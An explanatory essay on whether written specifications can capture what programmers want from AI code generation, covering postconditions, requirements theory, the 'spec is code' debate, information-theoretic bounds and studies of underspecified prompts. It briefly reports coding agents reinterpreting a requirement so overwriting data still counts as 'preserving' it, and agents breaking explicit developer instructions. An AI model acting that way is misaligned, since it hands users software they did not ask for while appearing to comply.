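# Can specifications fully capture what a programmer wants from AI code generation?

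## What does it mean for a specification to capture intent?

In AI code generation, a person describes a program and a language model writes it. Software engineers call the description a specification, whether it is a sentence, a few worked examples, a set of tests or a formula in logic. A specification nearly always leaves some decisions to the model. Software engineers were asking how much of what a person wants a specification can capture, and how anyone could tell, long before language models existed.

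A request to remove duplicates from a list of integers can mean two different things. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one programmer might keep a single copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. The example comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, point out that the problem calls for [1, 3, 4], though many people would expect the other answer. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the code that a language model typically returns for such a request. The single line of Python runs and looks right, but it keeps the first copy of each number, which is wrong for this problem.

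A postcondition can separate the two readings. This is a condition that must hold of a function's result whenever the function finishes. Lahiri's has two parts, which come to this in Python:

```
# no number that repeats in the input is in the output
assert all(nums.count(v) == 1 for v in out)

# every number that occurs once in the input is in the output
assert all(v in out for v in nums if nums.count(v) == 1)
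```

The output [1, 2, 3, 4] fails the first check because 2 occurs twice in the input. The second check is needed because a function that always returns an empty list would pass the first. Even together, the checks allow more than one output. [4, 3, 1] passes both, and so does [1, 1, 3, 4], even though the function is supposed to remove duplicates and has added a second 1.

Intent has to cover everything the programmer or client would accept or reject in the finished software, including things they never mentioned or have not thought of yet. A specification is any statement of what the program should do. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* defines the term about as broadly, including prose requirements, interface descriptions, state machines and even working reference programs.

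Verification checks that a program meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification states what its author meant, and NASA's handbook extends this to requirements that are only implied. A program can pass verification even when its specification would fail validation. Suppose a model writes a function that keeps one copy of each number in a list, along with a postcondition that requires the same behavior. The function will always satisfy the postcondition, but a user who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely will still have the wrong program.

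### Kinds of specification

Prose is the loosest kind of specification, and no machine can check a program against it directly. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* says a model working from prose guesses what the developer wants, much as a programmer who imports a library after skimming its README guesses how it behaves.

Input-output tests are stricter. A test pairs an input with the expected result, such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] with [1, 3, 4], and a computer can run it. According to Galois, tests are the most common specifications in engineering practice. But a test doesn't specify the result for any other input. In an example from the newsletter Computer Things, a function that should return the largest number in a list could return the largest absolute value and still pass its test. Property-based testing covers more inputs. The programmer states a general property, such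 as that each element of a sorted list is no greater than the next, and a tool checks it on thousands of random inputs.

Runtime contracts are conditions inside the program, like the two checks above. A precondition must be true of the program's inputs, and a postcondition must be true of its results. The computer evaluates them each time the code runs, so they apply to every input the program receives, but they detect a fault only when it occurs.

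Logical contracts look similar, but programmers write them in languages built for proof, such as Dafny or Verus, where a condition can apply to every element of every possible list. Before the program runs, a prover either proves that the condition holds for all inputs or fails to.

Domain-specific languages are at the far end. Each is a notation for one narrow kind of task, and a specification written in it is complete enough for a tool to generate the code. Lahiri's example is 3D, a language for describing binary message formats. A compiler turns a 3D description into a C or Rust parser that is correct by construction. A system called 3DGen uses language models to write 3D descriptions from standards written in prose, and it has produced parsers for 20 network formats.

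This ordering ranks specifications by how strictly a machine can hold a program to them, which is different from how much of the intent they contain. Endres and colleagues note that the postcondition "true" is perfectly formal and that every program satisfies it. Conversely, the single test above rejects [4, 3, 1], which the two-part postcondition accepts, but the test is stricter only about that one list and doesn't apply to any other.

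### The acceptable set

It is cleaner to compare specifications by the programs they allow. Let A, the acceptable set, be all the programs that would satisfy the intent. A specification also defines a set, the programs that satisfy it. Course notes from MIT define a strong specification as one with a small set of legal implementations. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks for the proof language Lean, likewise treats a specification as ideal when its set is exactly the set of correct programs.

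A specification is too weak if it admits a program outside A, and too strong if it rejects a program inside A. It can be both at once. If the two-part postcondition also required the output to be in ascending order, it would reject an acceptable function that keeps the numbers in their original order, but it would still allow the incorrect output [1, 1, 3, 4].

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search problem to show how a postcondition can be too weak or too strong. Given a sorted array, the program must return the leftmost position of a number k, or -1 if k is absent. A postcondition that asks only for some position holding k is too weak. With k = 20 and the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting positions from zero, it accepts 3 although the correct answer is 1. A postcondition that doesn't allow -1 is too strong, because it rejects a correct program whenever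 k is absent.

A stricter precondition makes a contract weaker, which often causes confusion. If the precondition requires a strictly increasing array, the program doesn't have to handle [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], so more programs satisfy the contract. If the precondition doesn't require sorted input, the contract is too strong for binary search, which relies on order but would now have to handle arrays such as [3, 2, 3].

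Researchers disagree on what makes a specification "sound" or "complete". Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it is not too weak and complete if it is not too strong, while Lahiri uses the two terms the other way round.

The two faults also have different consequences. Agarwal and colleagues write that a specification that is too weak may lead a verifier to certify an incorrect program, while one that is too strong may make a correct program fail. Only the failure gives someone a reason to look at the specification again.

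Underspecification, or leaving a choice open, is not in itself a fault. If the user does not care about order, functions that return [1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1] can both belong to A, and a specification is not too weak just because it allows either. But it is hard to imagine a user who would accept [1, 1, 3, 4].

### Facts about the world

A list is an easy example because the whole problem is inside the computer. Most software is meant to have some effect outside the computer, and such software can meet a sensible-looking specification and still not do what the customer needed. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account of this in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave summarizes the paper's lesson as that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

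In their framework, a requirement is a condition on the world that the customer wants to be true. A specification covers only the machine's behaviour where it meets the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that it must give the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing more about its surroundings. Domain knowledge consists of facts that hold whatever the machine does. The satisfaction argument is the claim that the specification (S) and domain knowledge (K) together imply the requirement (R). *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) writes this in the usual notation as S, K ⊢ R.

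Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot detect entries or make anybody pay, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Visitors must push the barrier before each entry, and they cannot push it while it is locked. The software therefore only has to keep pushes from exceeding coins, which it does by locking the barrier when the two counts are equal. It must lock the barrier before the next push can occur. The turnstile's hydraulic damping guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between pushes, so the specification uses that figure as the deadline. The customer's request doesn't include these facts about the turnstile, but the programmer needs them to know what to build.

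Meeting a specification guarantees that the requirement is met only while the assumptions about the world hold. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up. The requirement is that the brake release when the driver wants to start, and the design assumes that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioning also speeds it up, so on a hot day the brake can release when the driver doesn't want to move, even though the software meets its specification. Someone writing requirements for a handbrake might well not think of the air conditioning.

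Van Lamsweerde suggests that a false assumption of this kind may also lie behind a serious incident in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. A slide from MIT CSAIL reduces the case to three statements. The specification disabled the system exactly when the wheels gave no pulses, while the requirement was to disable it exactly when the plane was airborne. The assumption linking the two was that a plane is airborne exactly when its wheels give no pulses. This assumption fails when a plane aquaplanes, because its wheels may not turn even though it is on the runway.

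Coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps with little supervision, add their own premises to this argument. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe a task that called for a method to repair a record's failed fields with new data while preserving its good fields. The agent considered a design that did this, then switched to one that could overwrite good fields, because it took "preserving" to mean only that the fields would still be present in the result. The design satisfies the requirement under that premise, but nothing in the task supports the premise, and the code failed two of its 69 evaluation tests.

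### Three senses of "fully capture"

A specification might be said to fully capture intent if it determines a single program. A reference implementation comes close because it determines the output for every input, but that output can be wrong. The model's one-line function, used as the specification for "remove duplicates", would leave no doubt about the output, but the HumanEval problem requires a different list. Most people also don't need a specification to determine a single program, because A usually contains many programs whose differences nobody minds.

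The user needs a specification that allows at least one program and allows only programs the user would accept. The first condition rules out self-contradictory specifications, which meet the second only because they allow no programs. A loose specification can meet both conditions if the user would accept many different programs. Showing that an English request has two readings therefore shows only that it does not determine a single program. To show that the request is too weak, one must also show that it allows a program this user would reject.

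A specification might happen to admit only acceptable programs without anyone being able to confirm it. Checking would mean comparing it with the full set of acceptable programs, which is not written down anywhere. In Lahiri's view, only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, but users have not thought through every case themselves. Agarwal and colleagues face the same obstacle when they grade specifications. They don't have the full relation between inputs and acceptable outputs, so they run each specification against sample cases and count a pass as evidence of faithfulness, but not proof.

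Until recently, programmers could still catch a misreading of their intent by looking at the code. The first AI coding tools, around 2021, suggested a line or a small block at a time, and the developer reviewed each suggestion before accepting it. Agents now write, test and debug whole features. Andrej Karpathy's term "vibe coding" describes people who state what they want in plain language and accept the result with little or no review. Lahiri, who proposes having AI translate informal intent into checkable specifications, argues that such specifications then become the only safeguard that scales. Lahiri is advocating for this approach, and the claim overlooks users who run the software and complain. But complaints come after the damage, and the underlying point that people review less of the code seems right. A Python programmer who reads `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` can see that it keeps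 one copy of each number, but a user who never opens the file has to notice this in the output.

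## Is a complete specification just the program in another form?

When users stop reading code, the specification has to contain the decisions that the code used to contain. Many programmers doubt that this saves any work, since a specification detailed enough to settle every decision might be as long and exacting as the program. Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the programming blog Haskell for all, made this case in March 2026 in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*. Gonzalez was replying to people who want to write a specification and leave the programming to coding agents because they believe the specification will be simpler than the code. Gonzalez argues that prose precise enough to produce working software reliably has to become either code or a structured English that is effectively code.

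### The Symphony specification

Gonzalez's example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that watches a team's task board and starts a coding agent on each open task. OpenAI published a version in the programming language Elixir, but its engineers describe Symphony as essentially a document called SPEC.md. On Symphony's GitHub page, OpenAI invites readers to have a coding agent build the program from that document in any language.

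Much of SPEC.md resembles code. It lists the fields of each record with their types, and it gives pseudocode for the startup procedure. One line sets how long Symphony waits, in milliseconds, before it retries a failed task:

```
delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), agent.max_retry_backoff_ms)
```

The wait is 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, then 40, and from the sixth failure on it stays at the default cap of five minutes. A programmer could paste the line into most languages with small changes.

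Gonzalez also took up OpenAI's invitation and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Gonzalez had to prompt Claude to fix. The program then ran without error messages, but when Gonzalez gave it a ticket asking for a blank Git repository, the agent it started kept running silently without making progress.

By Gonzalez's measure, SPEC.md is about one sixth the size of the Elixir code. Gonzalez considers that already long, and compares trying to fix the document by lengthening it to Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicts. A reader on the programmers' forum Lobsters, where Gonzalez posted *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* as Gabriella439, drew the opposite conclusion from the difference in size. The reader counted 3,388 lines of Markdown in the repository against 16,063 of Elixir, which is nearer a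 fifth, and argued that a gap that large shows the two are different things. Another reader had written a detailed specification with an AI's help, had an agent build from it, and cleaned up the resulting code, which ended up shorter than the specification. The ratio evidently varies a good deal between projects.

The Haskell build was a single trial with one agent, in one language, from a document still marked as a draft. Six weeks later Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had built the Elixir version in one attempt and had also succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. They don't explain how they judged success or when those runs took place. They also used the runs to find ambiguities in SPEC.md, so the drafts must have left open some things they wanted settled. At least one outside developer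 has since built a version with its core in Rust, which *From Spec-Driven Work to Work Orchestration* introduces as an implementation of the Symphony design. This version shows that the design is usable, but not that an agent can turn the document into a working program unaided.

Even repeated failed builds would not show that SPEC.md is too weak. The Haskell program may have violated it, since SPEC.md includes a timeout for agents that stall. Gonzalez's other example has the same problem. YAML, a common format for configuration files, has a very detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, and Gonzalez notes that most YAML software still doesn't conform. But software can only fail to conform if the specification rules out what it does, so the fault there lies with the implementers, not the specification.

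Gonzalez is more convincing about how much work a specification takes. *Building Symphony*, by the engineer who created the program, describes starting from the reference implementation, extracting its ideas into text, and then repeatedly having Codex implement the text in different languages and fixing the gaps. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say the document came before the Elixir version, but they too had two earlier working versions to draw on. In both accounts, writing SPEC.md did not spare its writers the work of building the program.

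### Dijkstra against native tongues

Gonzalez's explanation for this comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* in the late 1970s. Some people at the time wanted machines that would take instructions in English or Dutch, to shift work from the programmer to the machine. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across an interface is also work, and changing the interface can add work on both sides. He cited the history of mathematics as a warning. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that the modern civilized world could emerge only thanks to the formal symbols of people like Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole.

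Dijkstra valued symbols because a few simple rules govern their use and exclude a great deal of nonsense. He wrote that the "naturalness" of ordinary language comes down to how easily people can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". "Remove duplicates" isn't nonsense, but it has the fault that worried him, because it sounds like a complete instruction and gives a reader no reason to question it.

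Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to make as to use. Engineers have now made them, but his point about the difficulty of using them has held up better. That point supports using formal notation, which does not have to be a program. A postcondition written in logic also follows the kind of strict rules he admired. One of the Lobsters readers quoted Dijkstra's view that a solid product consists of a program, a functional specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. Such a proof would be pointless if the specification and the program were the same text.

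### Counting programs

Information theory makes the argument more exact. A description b bits long is one of 2^b possible strings of zeros and ones. With a fixed rule for turning descriptions into programs, b bits can therefore distinguish at most 2^b programs, so three bits can distinguish at most eight. To be able to request any one of N programs, a user needs descriptions of about log₂ N bits.

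A function that takes five yes-or-no answers and returns yes or no has 32 possible inputs. There are therefore 2^32 such functions, roughly 4.3 billion, and identifying one takes 32 bits, the length of a table listing its result for each input. Another notation can describe a few functions, such as "always yes", more briefly, but only by making the descriptions of others longer. If every function is equally likely to be the one somebody wants, no notation is shorter than the table on average.

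Joel Spolsky drew this conclusion about software nearly two decades before Gonzalez, in *Talk at Yale* (2007), a lecture posted on the blog Joel on Software. He argued that a specification complete enough to generate a program must contain as many bits as the program, because each bit is a decision that either the specification's writer or the programmer has to make. He called compiling specifications into programs the software equivalent of a perpetual motion machine.

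The count is correct only for someone who wants one particular program. Suppose that only 12 of the 32 combinations can occur, and that the model has that information. The user then has to specify only 12 results, which takes 12 bits. The other 20 results can be anything, so 2^20 functions, about a million, are all acceptable. Somebody still has to set those 20 bits, as Spolsky's argument requires, but a model can set them by any rule and the user will never notice.

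Spolsky also wrongly assumed that a specification must define everything about a program before a machine can prove anything about it. A prover can establish that a function always returns its list in ascending order even if the specification doesn't mention speed, memory or the layout of the code.

### The crossover theorem

Between a request that any program would satisfy and one that only a single program would satisfy, there ought to be a point at which prose stops being the shorter way to ask. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, derive a formula for it. They imagine a user who has some output Y in mind, which here is a program. The user would also accept other programs, and these form the acceptable set A. The user writes a description U, and the model turns it into a program Ŷ. Four quantities,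 all in bits, decide the comparison:

- H is the entropy of Y, the average number of bits that the best possible code would need to single out the program the user has in mind, given how likely people are to want each program.
- R is the redundancy of the programming language, meaning the number of bits by which real code exceeds that minimum. Writing the program directly therefore costs H + R.
- σ is the specificity of the task. It is the least information that Ŷ must share with Y for Ŷ to fall in A with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for failure. If any program will do, σ is 0. If only Y will do, it is H.
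- Δ is the translation gap, the price of describing programs in a language that people also use for everything else. If p(y) is the probability that someone wants program y, and q(y) is the probability that natural language in effect assigns to it, then Δ is the average of log₂(p(y)/q(y)) over the programs people want. It is never negative.

The derivation begins with a chain. The user's idea of the program determines what is acceptable, that determines the description, and the model sees only the description. Information can be lost at each step of such a chain but never gained, a result known as the data processing inequality. So Ŷ cannot share more information with Y than U does, and U must carry at least σ bits about Y. Putting those bits into prose adds the translation gap, which makes the cost of prose at least σ + Δ. Code costs H + R whatever the value of σ, because a program spells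 out every detail whether or not the user cares about it. Prose can be shorter only if σ + Δ < H + R, which rearranges to

σ < H + R − Δ.

Suppose that H = 1000, R = 200 and Δ = 300. The code takes 1,200 bits and the threshold is 900. A loose task with σ = 400 needs at least 700 bits of prose, so prose may be shorter. A strict task with σ = 950 needs at least 1,250 bits, more than the code, so the user would do better to write the program. Being below the threshold doesn't guarantee that prose is shorter, because 700 bits is a minimum and real prose is wordier.

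The threshold also matters only if it lies below H, because no task can be more specific than H. The translation gap must therefore exceed the redundancy of the code. With R = 400 in the example, the threshold would be 1,100, and prose could be shorter even for a user who insists on one exact program. Wagner and colleagues expect programming languages to suit their domain well enough to keep R small, but they offer this as intuition and measure neither R nor Δ for any language. Their clearest illustration is an image of pure random noise, which has no redundancy. Code, by contrast, is full of repeated patterns, and the paper itself cites research finding that some formal languages are more redundant than English.

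The formula also has a fault. At σ = 0 the user would accept anything, so an empty message would do, yet the bound σ + Δ requires 300 bits. Wagner and colleagues define Δ as the extra bits needed to describe a program completely, but they add all of it to partial descriptions too. At full specificity the bound is sound. Prose needs at least 1,300 bits and code needs 1,200, so a crossover exists, but its position is less certain. If the gap grew in proportion to σ, for instance, the threshold in the example would move from 900 to about 923, and the strict task at 950 would still be shorter to write as code.

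### What the theorem leaves out

A coding agent rarely works from the prompt alone. It can also read the repository, earlier conversations and the project's notes, which the theorem's chain leaves out. These sources are what information theorists call side information, and they reduce how much information the prompt must contain. If the repository supplies 300 of the 950 bits in the strict example, the prompt needs only the other 650. Adding the translation gap brings the total to 950, well below the 1,200 bits of code. A programmer writing by hand can also write less code by calling existing functions, but a compiler won't infer a naming convention or an error-handling style from the surrounding files.

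The counting argument still holds when a request relies on an existing repository. For a given repository, b bits distinguish at most 2^b programs, but the same bits can pick out different programs in another repository. This is why "add a settings page like the others" can be a precise request in one project and useless in another.

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They recommend hybrids of formal and natural language, and they count an agent that receives existing code along with new requirements as one. They also point out that users often have to try several times, which adds to the effort of using prose, and that learning a programming language takes effort too, which counts against code. Their evidence that prompts grow as people become more particular comes mainly from image generation, where Midjourney users wrote longer and more complex prompts as a session went on.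 For code, they rely on studies of quality and developer speed, which don't test the formula.

The theorem also leaves out contracts, and this omission matters more for Gonzalez's claim than the first. The theorem compares prose with the finished output, because the paper treats the output format as the formal language. A contract is formal, so it avoids most of the vagueness of English, but unlike the finished output, it can be limited to the properties the user cares about.

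### Short contracts and long programs

Consider a program that splits a number into two factors. For any whole number n that is not prime and is greater than 1, it must return p and q such that

```
assert p > 1 and q > 1 and p * q == n
```

For n = 91, the contract accepts only 7 and 13, in either order. It is complete for every n that is a product of two primes, but it contains no guidance on how to find the factors.

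A defender of Gonzalez can reply that there is also a program of only a few lines, which tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until one of them divides n. The reply works for many contracts. Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued in 1989 that specifications should not be executable, and Fuchs (1992) answered in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* by rewriting their examples in a logic language that a computer could run. The specification for sorting requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input and to be in order. To run it, the computer generates rearrangements until it finds one in order. The integer square root of I is the number R for which R² ≤ I < (R+1)², and the computer finds R by counting upward. If a computer can check answers against a contract and list the possible answers one by one, a general search loop turns the contract into a program with a few extra lines.

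The contract and the shortest program that meets it are therefore often close in length, but that program may be too slow to use. A search through the rearrangements of a 20-item list may have to check about 2.4 quintillion of them, and trial division is hopeless on a number with hundreds of digits whose factors are both large. Fuchs agreed that such searches can be very inefficient and never meant them to replace the real implementation. A user who also wants the answer within a minute can add that to the contract in a few words, but programs that factor large numbers quickly are far longer than the few lines of trial division. The contract is much shorter than any fast program known to meet it, and users usually want a fast program.

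JavaScript shows the same thing at the scale of real software. According to one Lobsters reader, its specification is so detailed that at least two projects have tried to derive a working interpreter from the text, with some success. Yet the specification doesn't cover how to reclaim unused memory, and it describes maps and sets as plain lists even though it requires operations on them to be faster than a plain list allows. The reader concluded that the specification is simpler than a production engine such as Google's V8, and that nobody could get close to such an engine from the specification alone.

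So a contract can be complete and still leave nearly all the work undone. The counting argument measures information, and in the factoring case no information is missing, because n determines its factors. The contract lacks the computation that finds them, or the insight that makes the computation fast. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that for one simple formal language, deciding whether any program of a given type exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method may take time exponential in the length of the specification. The column adds that using English doesn't avoid the problem, because formal specifications are in effect a subset of English. However, these are worst-case results, and they apply to human programmers as much as to models. They don't show that the specifications people actually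 write are hard to satisfy, and Codex's six versions of Symphony suggest that many are not.

Spolsky complained that specifying a program only moves the problem. *Verifying Specifications* (2007), a blog reply from the same week, accepted that the bits of information cannot disappear but pointed out that abstraction can change their form. Moving the problem is also useful when a coding agent is available, because the agent then does the work of searching for a program.

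### Choices the user doesn't mind and choices the user expects

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a reply to the comic strip behind Gonzalez's post, defines a specification as sufficient if its author would be satisfied with any implementation of it, within reason. As long as a specification allows more than one program, it is different from code. The essay's example is a client who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometers. The request doesn't specify whether the tool is a website or a phone app, or whether a mile is 1.6 kilometers or 1.609. The essay argues that the request was sufficient if the client is happy with whatever Claude makes.

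That last step doesn't follow, because the client may be happy only because Claude happened to use 1.609. The client might have rejected a converter that used 1.6 and was 9 kilometers out over 1,000 miles. The client's satisfaction shows that Claude chose well that time, but sufficiency, by the essay's own definition, requires that the other permitted choices would have been acceptable too.

Wagner and colleagues call underspecification indifferent when the user would accept any of the options, and pragmatic when the user leaves something out because the model is supposed to infer it. In the pragmatic case, a wrong guess counts as a failure. A user who asks for "professional styling" may have a definite look in mind, or may discover a preference only on seeing the result. Delegation is also pragmatic, since a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" trusts the engineer's judgment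 but would not accept just any deployment.

SPEC.md contains both kinds of gap. Its goals include recovering from temporary failures "with exponential backoff", meaning that the wait grows by a constant factor after each failure. The formula with the 10,000 in it comes later. Someone who doesn't mind whether the first wait is ten seconds or five needs only the goal, and for that person the formula is unnecessary code. SPEC.md also leaves open where implementations send their logs, which many teams wouldn't care about. Most teams would care whether agents need a person's approval before they run commands, but SPEC.md leaves that open too.

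Both kinds of omission make a request shorter, but only indifference removes the need for the information. When the user expects the model to infer something, the information has to reach the model some other way. Topos Institute's *Trustworthy Reification* (2023) compares a prompt to a recipe, which is practical only because its writer trusts the cook to fill in the rest in line with the writer's values and context. A model that has learned what people usually want can meet some of these expectations without being told. For example, the essay on the mile converter excludes, as bad faith, a version that also mines cryptocurrency, which practically no client wants. But if a firm needs 1.6 because its printed tables use 1.6, the model can get it right only by luck unless that fact is in the request, the repository or an earlier conversation.

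The argument that a complete specification is just the program therefore rules out "fully capture" in one sense. A user who wants one exact program, down to details that nothing else in the project reveals, can't expect to get it from a description much shorter than the program. The argument doesn't apply to a user who only needs to exclude unacceptable programs, because a short specification can do that when most of the remaining choices don't matter. It also doesn't address whether anyone can know that a specification has excluded them. The client with the mile converter, for example, could read the request many times without noticing that it leaves the conversion factor open.

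## What do written instructions leave out, and does writing more help?

The mile converter's missing conversion factor is an omission. Prose can have other kinds of gaps, some of which are easier to spot.

### Kinds of gap

Some gaps come from a word with two meanings. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should keep only the strings in a list that contain a given "pattern". The pattern could be literal text or a regular expression, in which a dot stands for any character. If the list holds "cat" and "c.t" and the pattern is "c.t", a literal search keeps only "c.t", while a regular-expression search keeps both.

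References can be unclear too. Another of their requests is "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", where "it" could be the sorted list or the original one. In Python the two readings come to:

```
sorted(set(l))   # the unique elements, in ascending order
list(set(l))     # the unique elements, in no particular order
```

Yang and colleagues offer [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1] as an input that distinguishes the two lines, but in standard Python both return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] because of the way sets store small whole numbers. The input [1, 8] does distinguish them, since the second line turns it into [8, 1]. Somebody who tried the wrong version on a few small numbers would probably conclude that it sorts.

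Missing conditions are harder to notice. In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) take a request to sort a matrix "in ascending order according to the sum of its rows" and delete "in ascending order". The rest is still good English, but it allows `sorted(matrix, key=sum, reverse=True)`, which puts the row with the largest sum first. Edge cases go missing in the same way. Even the original request leaves open which of two rows with equal sums comes first.

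People also leave out qualities that they take for granted, such as security, speed and ease of maintenance. Suppose a request is to look up a user by name in a database. Either of these lines does that:

```
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both lines find Alice, but the first pastes the name straight into the database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can change what the database does. A lookup would also find Alice if it slowly read the entire table each time, or if the model had copied it into six different files. Almost everyone who asks for a lookup would reject at least one of these versions, but few write down why.

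Every codebase also has conventions that its regular contributors know but seldom mention. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens for language models. Some of Tiktoken's code handles surrogates, character codes that should come in pairs and cause problems when one appears alone. A request for a new encoding function might not mention surrogates, but the existing code and its comment suggest that the new function should handle them too.

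Finally, a request can contradict itself. If it asks for the unique elements of a list in ascending order and also in order of first appearance, no output for [4, 3, 1] can satisfy both. This happens in practice. Wang and Zhang note that SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult tasks in real codebases, needed a second version to correct task descriptions that contradicted their own tests.

A missing condition is harder to find by rereading than a contradiction or an ambiguous word, for models as well as people, because it isn't on the page. Akli and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to label task descriptions as complete, vague, badly formatted or missing a condition, and the two models chose the right label 46% and 51% of the time. A small model they trained for the job reached 81%. Its most common mistake was confusing complete descriptions with ones missing a condition. When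 they ran it on the original descriptions in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, it flagged 33 of 197 as incomplete, and three researchers who read those 33 agreed about 24 of them.

### What the gaps cost

To measure the cost of a gap, researchers usually take a good description, damage it, and keep the original tests. Akli and colleagues did this with ten models and three benchmarks. They had GPT-5-mini write three versions of each description, one with a single condition removed, one in vaguer words, and one with typing and formatting errors. The two strongest models solved these shares of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt:

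| Description | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| One condition removed | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Vaguer words | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Typing and formatting errors | 93.3% | 95.7% |

When a condition was missing, each of the ten models scored between 7.9 and 15.3 points lower on HumanEval, and larger models were not reliably less affected. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, most models lost less than two points, though GPT-5-mini lost four. Akli and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to the worked examples in the problem statements. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Without "distinct" and "positive", there is no smallest sum, because negative numbers can make it arbitrarily low. But the statement still gives the answer for n = 5 and k = 4 as 18, and a model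 can work back from that to 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6.

Examples can't be the whole explanation, since HumanEval descriptions often have them too. Contest problem statements are also much longer, so perhaps the remaining sentences repeat more of the deleted information.

Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to write ambiguities into 1,304 tasks and tested six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 on the results. The models' first-attempt pass rate fell by 7.22 points on average. GPT-4 accounts for about half of that drop. It lost nearly 30 points on most of the tasks, whichever kind of ambiguity they contained. Such a uniform drop may come from the test setup rather than the wording. Without GPT-4, the average loss is closer to four points.

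Some of the remaining loss also comes from mismatches between rewritten tasks and their tests, rather than from misunderstanding. One rewritten task is to find the product of a number's digits. The original task was to multiply only the odd digits, and the tests still expect 15 for 3526. A model that follows the rewritten instruction multiplies all four digits, gets 180, and fails.

Both experiments therefore measure how often a model can guess a detail removed from its instructions. The models guessed fairly well, but they may have memorized the original descriptions, since HumanEval has been public since 2021. Neither experiment includes a model from late 2026. Newer models may well guess better, but they can't deduce that somebody wanted only the odd digits if the instructions don't say so.

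In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and GPT-5.4 traced 44% of those misreadings to an important gap in the instructions. In one case, a developer asked for pagination, wanting separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. More of the episodes, 38%, involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction, and in nearly three quarters of those GPT-5.4 found no better explanation than that the agent had failed to follow it.

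By this count, the AI failed to follow instructions more than twice as often as developers failed to specify what they wanted. The count probably understates omissions from the instructions, because it covers only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the chat. A developer who never thought of a condition is unlikely to complain that it is missing. GPT-5.4's classifications of the causes also matched those of human experts only 72% of the time.

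Some evidence suggests that wording matters less than the size of the job. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analyzed 45,769 tasks attempted by an agent running the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Success depended mainly on how scattered the correct change was and how large the codebase was. The language of the request was among the leading predictors only for tasks of medium difficulty. But they measured language by counting features such as pronouns and chains of conjunctions, and these counts cannot reveal conditions that the request left out.

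### Spec-driven development

If missing conditions make models fail, one remedy is to write down more of them before the agent starts. In spec-driven development, a written specification guides the agent as it writes the code. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, described three tools for it in October 2025 (*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*).

Kiro, an editor from Amazon, turns a prompt into three documents. The first lists requirements as short "user stories", each with acceptance criteria in a fixed form. For the zoo turnstile, a criterion might be "given a locked barrier, when a visitor inserts a coin, then the barrier unlocks". The second document sets out a technical design, and the third divides the work into tasks. Kiro's *From chat to specs* explains that the user can review and edit these files before the agent writes any code. The agent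 then works from the files instead of the earlier conversation.

GitHub's Spec Kit works with several coding agents and follows a similar sequence of specification, plan and task list. It adds a "constitution", a file of rules for the whole project. It also produces supporting files, such as notes on the data model and on what the agent has learned about the existing code. In Böckeler's test, it produced eight files for a single feature. GitHub tells users that they should verify the documents at each stage as well as steer.

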